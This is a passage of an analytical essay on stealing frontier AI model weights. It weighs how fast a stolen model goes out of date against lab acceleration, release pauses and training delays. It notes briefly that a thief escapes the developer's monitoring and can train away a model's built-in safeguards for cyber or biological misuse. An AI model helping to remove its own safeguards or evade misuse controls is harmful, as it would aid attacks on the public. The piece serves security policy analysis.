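On that index, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025, according to 新智元. If a thief were delayed by four months, the lab would move five points beyond the targeted model at the earlier rate and nearly ten at the newer one. Ten points is about twice the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate would put the four-month gain between 6.5 and 15 points.

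Anthropic suggested in August that new tools and evaluation methods might have caused a one-time jump in its scores, which would not have made later models go out of date any faster. METR tested this by using models up to Mythos 5 to predict the scores of four later ones. 新智元 reports that assuming continued faster growth gave the better prediction in 81% of statistical samples, with an error of 1.9 points compared with 3.9 for a single jump. The test covered only four models, but the result favors a lasting change. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, so the attacker's window could shrink further.

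METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, so a service watching data centers could easily have missed the change and planned an operation around the old pace.

However, faster progress at the lab doesn't necessarily make a stolen model less useful, because its value also depends on how good the attacker's own models are. Suppose a finished model is 12 points (an invented figure) ahead of the attacking country's best model, and that country improves by 15 points a year. After a four-month delay, the stolen copy is still seven points ahead. If the country's developers also speed up to 29 points a year, the lead falls to just over two points.

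Some evidence suggests that other developers have sped up less than Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. But METR offers other explanations for the difference, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Assessing the threat would also require knowing the pace of Chinese developers in particular, which an average over all developers doesn't show.

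### Paused releases and delayed training

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several measures that could give a thief more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that governs how fast AI companies advance, and describes some first steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

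Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

A release pause gives the thief longer to obtain a model before the public does. Anthropic's November model can stay ahead of everything on sale even if the company has a better one by January. But a competitor can end that lead. In the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI or Google released an equally strong model in February, the thief would have much less reason to steal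 Anthropic's.

Delaying a training run affects how soon the lab replaces its best model, but the size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pretrained, as it seems to have done with three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. No public information rules this out. But each of the three internal models on Kaplan's chart has a lower pretraining loss than the one before, so a break in pretraining could interrupt that sequence.

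The delay may also do little to slow AI as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the results when training starts. The next model itself could still arrive six weeks late and be better than it would have been, which would suit a thief who was still working on the November model.

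Anthropic's announcements also helped outsiders judge how long it might be before that model was replaced. In less than a week, the company revealed that it had paused releases, that its next pretraining run would start in January at the earliest, and that it had a model well ahead of Fable 5.2. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and further training follows. A foreign analyst could reasonably guess that the new run would not produce a replacement for the November model before spring, though improved versions of existing models might appear sooner. However, Anthropic is using the same weeks to strengthen its security, so the attacker may have more time but find the weights harder to reach.

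Another of Amodei's proposals makes security especially important. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. The AI Futures Project expects that a 60- to 90-day wait, introduced in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

A thief wouldn't obey the waiting period. In the example above, a service with access in place had its copy after about 52 days, so it could use the model for AI research before the lab was allowed to. It would still need enough chips and a research program that could use them. The 14-day version wouldn't give a thief this head start, because even a very fast service would need more than 14 days to recognize the model. A longer wait would be safer if the lab first showed that it could protect the weights. Amodei wants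 companies to assess security risks whenever they start using a new frontier model internally.

### What a stolen model is worth after release

An intelligence service may still want to steal the weights of a model that anyone can pay to use. The developer normally keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief with a copy avoids these controls and can also train away the safeguards inside the model.

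How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants them for. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote its 2024 study of weight security, distinguishes competition between countries from harm that someone could do with a single model. In a competition, a stolen model is worth less because the developer will soon have a better one. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a stronger one appears, and this case worries Nevo most.

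Nevo adds that a stolen model might still put a competitor years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That estimate again seems too high for China, unless the copy speeds up China's own research, because Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A gain of years is more plausible for a country with no serious AI industry, although such a country could also use other developers' free models.

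RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American labs have made distillation harder. If that is right, a stolen model would stay competitive for longer, and China would have more reason to steal one.

The potential for harm doesn't last forever either. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders use similar models to find and fix the same flaws, as Mozilla did with Mythos. But many organizations are slow to update their software, and an old model could keep finding ways to attack them. Help with a biological weapon would probably stay dangerous for longer, because people's vulnerability to a disease is harder to fix than a software flaw.

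A stolen copy also adds little once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. For many abilities, that may happen within a year of the original's release. A general score would not show when downloadable models had caught up on a particular dangerous ability, since their developers may have focused on other abilities.

A service that wants a model for this kind of use can tolerate a long recognition lag. It can wait for the system card, pay to test the model on ordinary tasks and then decide whether the weights are worth stealing. Distillation is a poor substitute for theft here, because the developer's safeguards block many of the answers the service would want to train on. Waiting also reduces the risk of taking the wrong model, which matters if the service expects only one chance.

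A country that wants to use a stolen model to overtake its rivals needs the newest one, so it has to act on the incomplete evidence available before release. A lab that protects a model's weights well only until the next model is ready would hinder that country, but would leave the older model, which is still dangerous, exposed to attackers who can wait.
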